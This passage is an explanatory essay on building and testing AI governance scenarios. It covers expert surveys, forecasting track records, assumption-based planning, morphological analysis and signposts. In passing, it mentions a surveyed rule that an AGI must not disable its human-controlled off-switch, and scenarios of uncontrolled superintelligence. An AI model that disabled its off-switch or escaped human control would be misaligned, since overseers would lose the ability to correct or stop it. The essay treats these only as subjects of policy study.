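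If the panel were a random sample of a larger group of experts, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people would be about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near one half, this gives 6.5 percentage points with 229 people, and a little over 7 with the smaller numbers who rated each model.

Comparing two models requires a margin of error for the difference between them. The first- and last-placed models are about 9 points apart. If separate groups had rated them, the margin would be about 10 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. But mostly the same people rated both. If those who liked one model tended to like the other, the margin would be smaller, and the lead might be real. Checking this would require each person's answers, which the project did not publish. The 4-point gap between first and second place is much too small to support any conclusion.

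Even this calculation understates the uncertainty in the ranking, because the panel was not a random sample and participants could see one another's answers. A larger survey that recruited people the same way would shrink the calculated margin of error without correcting either problem.

Question order may also have affected the answers. One participant wrote that the multi-stakeholder body was "better than the other two", evidently meaning the two models that came before it in the questionnaire.

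The ranking also depends on which answers the organisers count. They used the share of favourable ratings, which puts supervised chips just ahead of the two UN divisions. If ratings are scored from 1 for "very low" to 5 for "very high", the order reverses, with the divisions averaging 3.16 and the chips 3.07. About 36% of those who rated the chip proposal expected it to have low or very low effectiveness, compared with 20% for the multi-stakeholder body and about 25% for each of the others. That difference is larger than the ranking differences and harder to explain by chance.

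This split is more useful to a scenario writer than the ranking, because participants explained it in their comments. One argued that anyone with a good gaming computer could develop AI, so guarding a few centres would achieve little. Another worried about countries outside the treaty. The writer can ask how much computing power a dangerous system would need, and what would happen to the treaty if that amount fell.

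Participants agreed much more about rules for AGI than about who should impose them. Three-quarters gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a rule that an AGI must not disable its human-controlled off-switch, and 74% did so for a rule that it must identify itself as AI. Far fewer rated any governance model "high or very high" on a five-step scale, even though that is probably easier to reach than 9 out of 10.

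The project's recommendations do not reliably show what the panel favoured most. Only 28% of the panel rated learning from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties at 9 or 10, the lowest share in that group of questions, yet this is the first recommendation on the project's list for the UN.

### Effective if adopted, or likely to be adopted?

The survey asked how effective each model would be. Participants did not all answer as if the world had adopted the model, which is the natural reading of the question. One wrote that the proposed chip treaty would limit economic growth, which is a judgement about the treaty in operation. Another wrote that the genie was already out of the bottle, which is closer to a judgement that nobody could put the treaty into practice. The participants who expected decentralised development to happen anyway might have rated it highly for that reason,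 or poorly because they feared the result.

The distinction can change a rating from one extreme to the other. Suppose an expert gives the chip treaty a 5% chance of adoption and, if adopted, an 80% chance of preventing a disaster. The chance that it is adopted and works is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. She could honestly answer "very high" or "very low", depending on whether she takes the question to assume adoption.

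Some participants had reasons for their scores other than what they thought would happen. One gave 10 to monitoring for signs of superintelligence, partly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. The same person gave 7 to an AGI that can tell how people act from how they should act, doubting that it was realistic but wanting people to strive for it. These are sensible reasons for a citizen to give, but they make the scores unsuitable as estimates of what would happen.

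Survey participants could first estimate how likely the United States and China are to ratify the treaty by 2030. They could then assume that both have ratified it and estimate the chance that somebody trains an unlicensed AGI within five years. A scenario that starts from ratification needs the second estimate and the reasons for it.

Even a well-worded conditional question can mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional and causal ones. Suppose forecasters expect fewer disasters in futures that have a UN agency for AGI. The agency might prevent disasters, or it might exist mainly in futures where the great powers already get on well. A governance scenario has to separate these two explanations, which it can do by describing what the agency does that nobody else would have done.

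AI systems can now supply some of these judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But governance scenarios need answers to conditional questions, and Astral Codex Ten describes an earlier test by the same institute in which AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best people on conditional questions.

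### A closed workshop

A workshop lets experts discuss their judgements with each other, but it doesn't produce numerical estimates. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

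Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers sent participants a background paper in advance. It was built on three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow (five possible paths), whether people can control the systems (two levels), and how many developers are at the frontier (three options). From the 30 possible combinations, the organisers chose five for discussion, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

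The experts discussed what each scenario would mean for national security and what governments could do about it, and later commented on a draft of the report, but they did not invent the scenarios. One of their ideas was for AI powers to agree on procedures for sabotage and retaliation, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. A survey that only asks people to rate a prepared list is unlikely to produce such an idea. In a workshop, a former diplomat can also ask what the other side would do next, so workshops are better than surveys for testing a scenario's chain of cause and effect.

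But the organisers' choices limited the discussion. They favoured the more extreme futures because governments had neglected them. They also left out the path on which AI reaches AGI by 2030 but not superintelligence, because they expected AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once. Someone examining an agency that licenses AGI would want to study the period between the two, however short, because that is when the agency would have to act.

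A reader of the workshop report cannot tell how many people supported an idea, or whether it came from an intelligence officer or from a company that would profit from it. The Delphi survey gives counts, but its comments usually have the same problem. Neither lets a reader match a view to the knowledge behind it. A writer who runs her own workshop could record each speaker's field but not their name, and take a private vote before and after the discussion.

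Researchers can also combine the methods. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used both Delphi-inspired expert groups and morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of several factors and removes contradictory combinations. It calls the result a record of how it combined these tools with its own judgement, and does not claim that others could repeat the method.

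### How well people have predicted AI progress

Experts' expectations about AI can be checked against what happened, unlike their views on a UN agency that does not exist. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

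The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most forecasts on the same panel were less optimistic. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

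Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had set his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score is low and progress is steady, it tends to multiply by a constant factor. An improvement from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent improvement from 10% is to 20%, though many people would instinctively expect 12%.

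Some forecasters did better. A survey at the start of 2025 asked people to predict several results for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most other tests, but it was about 20 points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that these forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

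Part of the difference may be the time span, since a forecast for the end of the year leaves less room for acceleration. But that cannot explain all of it, because the 2025 survey's median for FrontierMath was higher than the one Todd gave later for a date a year further off, even though Todd was among the optimists on his panel. Forecasts seem to depend heavily on who is on the panel, which is another reason to be careful with the Delphi ratings.

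Todd thinks people were also right to expect only small effects on employment and GDP by now. Together with the overestimate of public interest, this suggests that the technology can move faster than experts expect while society responds more slowly. The evidence is thin, but a scenario writer whose treaty depends on public alarm should not assume that alarm will grow as fast as AI capabilities.

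### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* lets readers check a whole scenario instead of separate forecasts. Published in April 2025, it follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from clumsy AI agents in 2025 to AI that automates coding and then to superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario about the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the earlier scenario's date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. That review is a friendly one, since Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*. People also tend to remember a scenario that proved accurate and forget the many that did not.

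In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the first months of the AI 2027 scenario against real events (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 0.65. At that rate, a development predicted for 12 months after the scenario's start would take about 18 months.

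Individual predictions varied widely around this average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. If every prediction had counted equally, the mean would have been 0.75 and the median 0.84.

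The writers judged most of their unmeasured predictions to be on pace, including that agents would be useful but unreliable and that coding tools would change how programmers work. This judgement is slightly weaker evidence because they were assessing their own predictions and describe one passage as an easy prediction.

For governance, the scenario's error about the leading company's lead matters more than the test scores. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among American companies at no more than two months. A company that is nine months ahead can stop for a safety check and still be first, but one that is only a few weeks ahead probably needs its rivals to stop too. A governance model that relies on the leader's restraint would then fail, which is hard to see in *AI 2027* because the scenario gives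 OpenBrain a longer lead.

By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the grade to about 0.75. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at between 0.7 and 0.9. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this estimate put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

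The November figure covers a single measure at a single company, so it does not replace the earlier grades. But a reader who saw only the February grade would have concluded that *AI 2027* was too fast, while the November update alone may suggest that it was too slow. The writers' expectations also moved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland, who worked on the same model with the same evidence, still had a median of January 2030.

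### What to do about dates

A writer should therefore include at least one version of a scenario in which AI moves faster than the expert panel's median and one in which it moves slower, rather than relying on one expert's date or the panel's average. The faster version is needed because most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. TheZvi likewise argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan must not assume there is time after 2027, and must not fail if the crucial events come later.

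*AI 2027* has so far been a better guide to what kinds of things would happen than to when. This is a reason to tie the events in a governance scenario to one another before giving them dates. For example, the writer can place an event "four months after AI systems take over most AI research" instead of "in June 2028". The scenario still needs dates eventually, because governments have to work around elections and parliamentary recesses, and a treaty may take years to enter into force.

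This evidence is of little use for judging how accurately experts predict the governance part of a scenario. Todd's scoring and the scoring of *AI 2027* mostly covered test results, revenue and computing power. Nobody has a comparable record of predictions about whether states would obey an AGI agency, and being right about FrontierMath does not make someone good at predicting what the Security Council would do. For the governance steps, the scenario writer should ask people who have negotiated or enforced agreements how likely an outcome is and why.

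The scenario then has to combine the two kinds of expertise in a single timetable. Suppose the invented agency will have trained its 200 inspectors by June 2028. If AI takes over most AI research in 2029, the inspectors will be at work a year before they are most needed. If it happens in 2027, the same agency, with the same powers and staff, will not be ready until after the developers have built the system it was meant to license.

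## Making a scenario's assumptions explicit

Whether the agency's inspectors are ready in time depends on the scenario writer's guess about when AI will take over most AI research. Writers often leave such guesses unstated, so readers have to find them before they can dispute them.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method, developed at RAND for the US Army, for finding the assumptions behind a plan. It defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that the plan depends on. A scenario's assumptions are the claims about the world, stated or not, that its course of events depends on. Some assumptions look like facts. Dewar and colleagues give the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which sounds like a count but rests on indirect measurement. A scenario's claim that the leading AI company is two months ahead of its rivals is similar.

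### Four kinds of assumption

A scenario has four kinds of assumptions. Technological assumptions concern what AI systems and the tools for monitoring them can do. Assumptions about motives concern what governments, companies and people want, and what they would give up to get it. Institutional assumptions concern powers, rules and money, such as whether an agency can punish a member. Assumptions about timing concern the order of events.

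Sorting assumptions this way helps a writer decide whom to ask. An engineer can judge whether inspectors could detect a hidden data centre, and a former diplomat can judge whether a government would let them in. Assumptions about the order of events are easier to miss because each event often falls within a different expert's knowledge. The engineer may know when a new chip will arrive, and the diplomat may know when a treaty will take effect, but both may miss that the scenario only works if the treaty comes first.

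### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the scenario's ending. Dewar and colleagues called these assumptions "important", but Dewar changed the term to "load-bearing" in a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*. The new term is clearer because a subject can matter a great deal without being load-bearing. For example, the Army spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its plan would have stayed the same if it had fought alone.

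The test is to negate an assumption and see whether the ending survives:

1. State the ending in one sentence.
2. For each earlier event, write down what must be true for it to happen.
3. Suppose that one of these assumptions is false, and change only what has to change as a result.
4. Follow the events forward again. If the ending changes, the assumption is load-bearing.

The table applies this test to the invented inspection scenario. In that scenario, one member refuses an inspection, which leads two others to stop reporting and leaves the agency's register half complete.

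| Kind | Assumption | If it is false | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Inspectors can detect a large data centre that nobody has registered | They never find the site, so nobody refuses them and the other members keep reporting | Yes |
| Motives | The host government cares more about the owner's taxes than about its standing in the treaty | It lets the inspectors in | Yes |
| Institutions | The agency cannot punish a refusal | The host pays a price, and the other two members keep reporting | Yes |
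| Order of events | The refusal comes before the treaty makes chip deliveries conditional on inspection | The host needs the chips and lets the inspectors in | Yes |
| Order of events | Inspectors find the site in March, not June | The same refusal happens three months later | No |

In the third step, a writer who is fond of an ending can nearly always keep it by inventing a new cause, such as a coup in the host country. It is safer to have somebody else rewrite the events.

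Negating one assumption at a time can also miss assumptions that matter. Suppose the host government has two reasons to refuse, the taxes and a secret military project at the site. It would still refuse if only one of these reasons were removed, so neither assumption looks necessary, yet the refusal needs at least one of them. The writer should therefore also negate together any assumptions that support the same event.

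An assumption can also fail in several ways. The US Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list ways this could have ended, including an invasion of Europe, a European request that the forces leave, and the disappearance of the threat. The threat did disappear, though Dewar and colleagues say planners would not have picked that as the most plausible change. If planners had examined only an invasion, they would have prepared for the wrong failure.

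A load-bearing assumption may still be very safe. Dewar illustrates this with a plan for a romantic dinner, which depends on the other person being free. That assumption is shaky for a first date but fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable deserve the most work.

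### How the UK government built its scenarios

The negation test starts from a finished story, but morphological analysis makes assumptions explicit earlier, when the writer decides which combinations of factors to rule out. The UK Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 to build scenarios about AI in 2030, and consulted more than 70 experts. It published them in 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*.

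GO-Science first chose five critical uncertainties: the capability of AI, who owns and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. It then described two plausible extremes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The team tested every extreme against every other and eliminated the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and GO-Science wrote a narrative for each.

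The final scenarios were less extreme than the grid they came from. For example, GO-Science rated capability at 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 in "AI 'Wild West'", where many actors run moderately capable systems. GO-Science had worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) rebuilt the set. It kept most of the uncertainties but separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it, after reviewers commented on the first set. The resulting six uncertainties are capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a five-point scale whose ends are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of mid-2026, and a 5 for security allows for some malicious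 use.

The separation matters in two of the new scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, and GO-Science scores capability at 3. Adoption is high in both, at 4 and 5, but labour displacement is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. In "Augmented Growth", social and legal pressures and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Without those pressures, "Augmented Growth" would turn into something like "Transformation Economy".

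### Striking out a combination by hand

Six uncertainties with five possible scores each can combine in 5⁶ = 15,625 ways, too many to examine one by one. Comparing two uncertainties at a time is much quicker.

The example uses three of the 2026 uncertainties and only the two ends of each scale. Capability is low if AI still struggles with long, open-ended tasks, and high if it outperforms experts at nearly everything. Adoption is low if people use AI mainly for certain tasks and tightly limit what it may do alone, and high if AI is everywhere and has a lot of freedom to act. Displacement is low if AI mainly helps workers, and high if it mainly replaces them, in large numbers. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

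Low adoption does not fit with high displacement, because employers can hardly replace huge numbers of workers with systems they use for only some tasks and do not trust to work alone. This rules out two of the eight combinations, one at each level of capability.

| Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Keep |
| Low | Low | High | Strike out: AI does too little to replace so many workers |
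| Low | High | Low | Keep |
| Low | High | High | Keep: many jobs consist of routine tasks |
| High | Low | Low | Keep: laws or distrust could limit the use of very capable AI |
| High | Low | High | Strike out, for the same reason as above |
| High | High | Low | Keep, but explain what protects the jobs |
| High | High | High | Keep |

When every factor has two states, striking out one pair of states removes a quarter of the combinations: two of the eight here, and it would have been eight of the 32 in the 2023 grid. A few such judgements can remove most of a grid, and a mistaken one discards a quarter of the possible futures.

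An analyst might mistakenly rule out a scenario that combines high capability with low adoption. GO-Science says that its 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but it accepts that this might not hold, for example if access is very limited or legal and cultural barriers persist. The link is therefore an assumption about causes, and the combination is not contradictory. None of the five 2026 scenarios combines very advanced AI with little use of it, but the 2023 set included one that did, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", with scores of 5 for capability and 2 for use.

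An agency that lets companies build advanced AI but seldom lets them release it would, if it worked, produce high capability and low adoption. The 2026 scenarios do not include that combination, so someone testing the agency would have to write another scenario. They would also have to ask whether anyone could bring such a world about, which a consistency check cannot show.

### Testing a governance model against these scenarios

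GO-Science left new UK government policy out of both sets so that officials could add their own policy and see how it performed in each future. If a scenario already included a British licensing law, officials could not easily tell what a second measure had contributed. In the 2023 set, GO-Science also avoided any largely favourable scenario, because most of its experts thought that governments would have to act to manage the risks. The 2026 set is more balanced and adds a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth".

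The scenarios leave out British policy but still make assumptions about governance. In "Augmented Growth", allied countries already share safety standards for the most capable systems, other countries comply only partly, and suspicion is growing that some are cheating. A licensing treaty would be easier to start there than in "Open Frontier", where the world has split into American and Chinese spheres of influence.

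A deeper problem is that GO-Science treats global cooperation as part of the background. This is reasonable for a British policy on schools or hospitals, which will hardly affect relations between the United States and China, but a treaty on AGI is meant to change those relations. Someone testing such a treaty should use the cooperation score to describe the world on the day governments sign, then let it rise or fall as they comply or cheat.

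GO-Science also gives no probabilities for its scenarios because it considers them outside the scope of the work. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities to its own scenarios but decided that readers should concentrate on each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. Without probabilities, success in four of the five UK scenarios does not mean that a governance model has an 80% chance of success. The experts chose the original five for variety, so the number in which a model succeeds depends partly on which futures they found interesting.

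It is more useful to ask where a governance model fails and why. In the "Open Frontier" scenario, open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are nearly as good as the best closed ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. This makes the scenario a hard test for the invented agency, which could inspect the data centre where a company trained such a model but could not recall the downloaded copies.

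### The Centre for Future Generations and RAND

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped those that mainly caused the others or resulted from them. Public backlash, for example, mostly affects other factors such as the chance of a treaty, while job losses depend largely on what AI can do. Each remaining factor is a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 (2⁹) possible combinations.

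One of the nine questions is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have made a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful AI. To adapt the method to a single governance model, the writer could fix the answer to this question at "yes", specify the agreement in detail, and study the 256 combinations of answers to the other eight.

The Centre published several of its reasons for ruling out combinations, so readers can check them. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become such a high national-security priority without very fast progress. This assumption about motives is doubtful, since governments can race because they expect a breakthrough or fear that a rival is close to one. In such a race, an agreement that let each side see the other's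 real progress might be especially valuable.

It also left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It excluded them to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, not because they seemed unlikely. That is reasonable for a short report, but a proposal to ban open-weight models will look better against this set than it should, because none of the scenarios shows what would be lost under a ban if the models turned out to be fairly harmless.

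A third combination shows why checking pairs is not always enough. It pairs a clear front-runner, a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, with a narrow American lead, which the Centre defines as less than a year over China. An American front-runner cannot satisfy both conditions. An international consortium could, so the Centre ruled out the pair only where there was no international agreement. But a Chinese front-runner could also satisfy both, if an American company that is behind counts as "less than a year ahead". Ruling out the pair therefore seems to depend on an unstated assumption that the front-runner will not be Chinese.

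Özcan and colleagues published the finished set of five scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, in July 2025. The scenarios differ in whether AI progresses fast or gradually and whether one actor dominates or many compete. Each begins with a list of assumptions and has two endings.

The negation test shows that some of these lists omit the most important assumption. "Plateau" lists four assumptions, including a hard limit on what larger models can do and the continued absence of truly autonomous systems. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes one last attempt with a huge training run. In one ending the run brings only modest gains, AI stocks fall, and society adapts at a comfortable pace. In the other it produces a reliable agent, a competitor releases a similar model, others remove that model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The result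 of the training run determines the ending, but it is not among the four assumptions, and the second ending contradicts two of them.

"Big AI" has two endings, which differ partly because of a legal detail. The United States restricts powerful open-weight models in both. In the first, Europe responds by building a competitive AI company. In the second, the American order also stops cloud providers from hosting large training runs for such models, claims to apply abroad, and comes with a threat to restrict chip exports. Europe ends up dependent on a few American companies. A writer who noted only "the US restricts open models" would miss the institutional assumption behind much of that dependence.

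"Diplomacy" is the most relevant of these scenarios to governance, but it assumes one of the hardest steps. Its listed assumptions include a widely publicised AI incident that leads to urgent international action, and public concern that pushes governments to act. Without these events, the global licensing system in one of its endings would probably never exist. The scenario can help a reader judge what such a system might do, including letting a few licensed companies dominate the market, but it is weaker evidence that an incident would persuade governments to create one.

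RAND's set has a simpler structure. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines two factors. The first is whether AGI development is centralised or spread among several actors. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The team wrote scenarios for all eight combinations, choosing futures for their impact rather than their probability, and revised them after 26 interviews.

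Pavel and colleagues admit that their two factors are not fully independent, because geopolitical decisions can also affect how centralised development is. One factor is the outcome, so each scenario has a fixed ending and the writers have to explain what would lead to it. The design with three outcome branches works the same way. A fixed ending makes it tempting to assume whatever would produce it, so the list of assumptions deserves at least as much attention as the story.

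After each story, Pavel and colleagues discuss its key assumptions. In the first scenario, several countries develop AGI, and the United States and its allies gain the most. This outcome relies on assumptions about technology (people can keep AGI under control), motives (companies find AGI profitable enough to keep investing) and institutions (allies cooperate to keep advanced chips from their adversaries). Because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone, the ending could move towards the second scenario, "Cold War 2", if the allies stopped cooperating. In that scenario, the United States and China reach roughly equal AGI despite trying to deny each other the resources to develop it.

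The first scenario also takes for granted that being ahead in AI brings a geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues say this is unclear, because a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefit. If so, the United States could win every technical race in the story and still not reach the ending it describes.

| Set | Factors | Possible combinations | Final set | How it presents assumptions |
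|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Five, with two extremes each | 32 | Five scenarios | As scores for each uncertainty |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Six, with five scores each | 15,625 | Five scenarios | As scores, each with an explanation |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no questions | 512 | Five scenarios, ten endings | In a list before each story |
| Pavel and colleagues | Two, with two and four options | 8 | Eight scenarios | In a discussion after each story |

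Of the three, RAND's discussions are the best example for writing governance scenarios because they explain what would follow if an assumption failed, which a score or a bare list does not. The Centre's practice of publishing its reasons for excluding combinations is also worth copying.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. In an example from Dewar and colleagues, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering an expensive platform to extract North Atlantic gas. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their energy markets to 35%, but better relations with Moscow could end the limit and bring in cheap Soviet gas.

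Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union reformed its economy and opened up to the West. They then asked who might lead such a change, and their candidates included the politician Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985, the planners had a clear sign that their assumption about gas prices might not hold. The example shows how specific a good signpost can be, but not how often signposts work, because it is a success story from a book on the benefits of scenario planning.

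Many signposts are less clear. Dewar and colleagues considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Neither one UN intervention nor three out of four would prove that this was happening. In such cases planners have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough, or they will be tempted to explain each new event away.

A signpost should also be hard to fake. If a scenario assumes that a company has paused training new models, an announcement from the company is a poor signpost. The electricity use of its data centres is a better one, but it is imperfect because the company could be using the same chips to serve customers.

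A clear signpost is useless if it appears too late. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking whether there will be any warning that an assumption is failing, and whether it will leave enough time to act. Suppose the invented agency needs two years to train its inspectors, but the first reliable sign that AI will take over AI research comes only six months before it happens. To have inspectors ready in time, the agency would have to start training them before the sign appears.

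Signposts can also show when a published scenario needs revision. In GO-Science's two slow-progress scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028. One possible signpost is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete on its own about half the time. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If it were still rising at that pace in 2029, the assumption of a slowdown would be doubtful. However, GO-Science warns that results on software tasks do not directly measure how well AI does messier kinds of work.

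### The assumptions that nobody listed

A list of assumptions contains only those that its writers noticed. A long and honest-looking list might make readers less suspicious of what is missing.

Experience with the method partly supports the objection. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a proposed Army doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They published a sample of nine and judged that only the implicit ones in that sample were arguably load-bearing. The Army had written down many assumptions that hardly affected its plan, but had not stated its assumption that its long-range weapons would work against a future enemy.

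People may also notice an assumption but prefer not to mention it. The same doctrine assumed that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years, which an army would be reluctant to question. Likewise, United Nations staff may be reluctant to write that their scenario depends on the Security Council reaching agreement.

Dewar accepts that no planner can identify every way a plan might fail, but he argues that an incomplete list of assumptions still helps other people find what is missing. He suggests presenting it with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites a newcomer to add something obvious. In late 2000, he and his colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before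 the company had finished doing so.

Planners can also look for hidden assumptions deliberately. They can search a plan for a problem it never discusses, such as what the Army would do if its weapons failed. Or they can use an exercise from a Delphi survey by Dewar and colleagues, who asked participants to imagine waking up after 30 years, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each participant could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed what the participants thought might change.

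A scenario writer could ask a treaty negotiator to list the ten questions she would need answered in 2035 to guess whether the scenario's invented agency still existed. If she asks whether the host country has changed governments, and the scenario doesn't mention it, the writer has probably found a hidden assumption.

When writing its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. Outside reviewers pointed out that rival countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings.

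These replies are convincing only if the outsiders know things the authors don't. All 16 people who began the Army's Delphi survey worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers. Pavel and colleagues interviewed mainly AI experts, and warn that their scenarios may share those experts' blind spots. The Centre excluded people who worked directly for industry from its group of 20 experts. This protected its independence but also left out the people who know best how AI companies make decisions.

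The same people also advise on several sets of scenarios. The Centre's experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who reported on the Ottawa workshop. They also included Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their report. If all these scenarios share an assumption, their agreement is weak evidence that it is true. A writer looking for hidden assumptions might learn more from a tax official in the host country, or from a lawyer who helps companies keep inspectors out.

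## Plausible, probable and feasible

Readers tend to ask whether a scenario's stated assumptions are realistic. That can mean four separate questions, and people who disagree about an AI treaty are often answering different ones.

Suppose the invented agency's treaty would open every large data centre in the United States and China to inspection by the end of 2030.

| Term | Question | An answer for this treaty |
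|---|---|---|
| Possible | Could any course of events, however strange, lead to it? | Yes. No law of nature forbids it. |
| Plausible | Could it happen, given what people know about the world? | Yes. An AI system might damage banks in both countries and frighten both governments into signing. |
| Probable | Is it more likely than not? | No. Both governments guard their AI projects closely. |
| Feasible | Could the actors bring it about if they tried, and at what cost? | Largely. They can find the biggest sites, but they would expose some commercial and military secrets. |

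If the deadline were next Monday, the treaty would still be possible but no longer plausible, because the agency has no inspectors and the US Senate has not seen the text. If, with the 2030 deadline, there is a 10% chance that both governments make a serious attempt and a 70% chance that such an attempt succeeds, the treaty is feasible but improbable, with a 7% chance overall. The banking disaster is a plausible route to the treaty but not a feasible one, because diplomats cannot include it in a plan.

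Feasibility also depends on who is acting. The United States and China could jointly open their data centres, but Kenya could not get them to do so.

GO-Science distinguishes possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures, but not feasible ones. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, and a minister who prefers the treaty still needs to know whether her government could secure it.

### Feasibility as a chance of success

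In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith refine the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They apply two tests. The first is whether the outcome would break a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, which would rule it out completely. The second is how probable success would be if the actor tried, given soft constraints such as money, institutions and culture. Soft constraints make success less likely, but people can sometimes change them.

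An agency that must inspect a chip factory in 2027 faces a hard constraint if construction won't finish until 2029. The rule that two-thirds of the US senators present must approve a treaty is a soft constraint, because a president can win senators over. The account also separates what actors can do now from what they could do later. An agency without inspectors cannot inspect anything this year, but it can start training them.

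If the treaty cannot come about unless governments try, its probability is:

P(treaty) = P(governments try) × P(treaty, given that they try)

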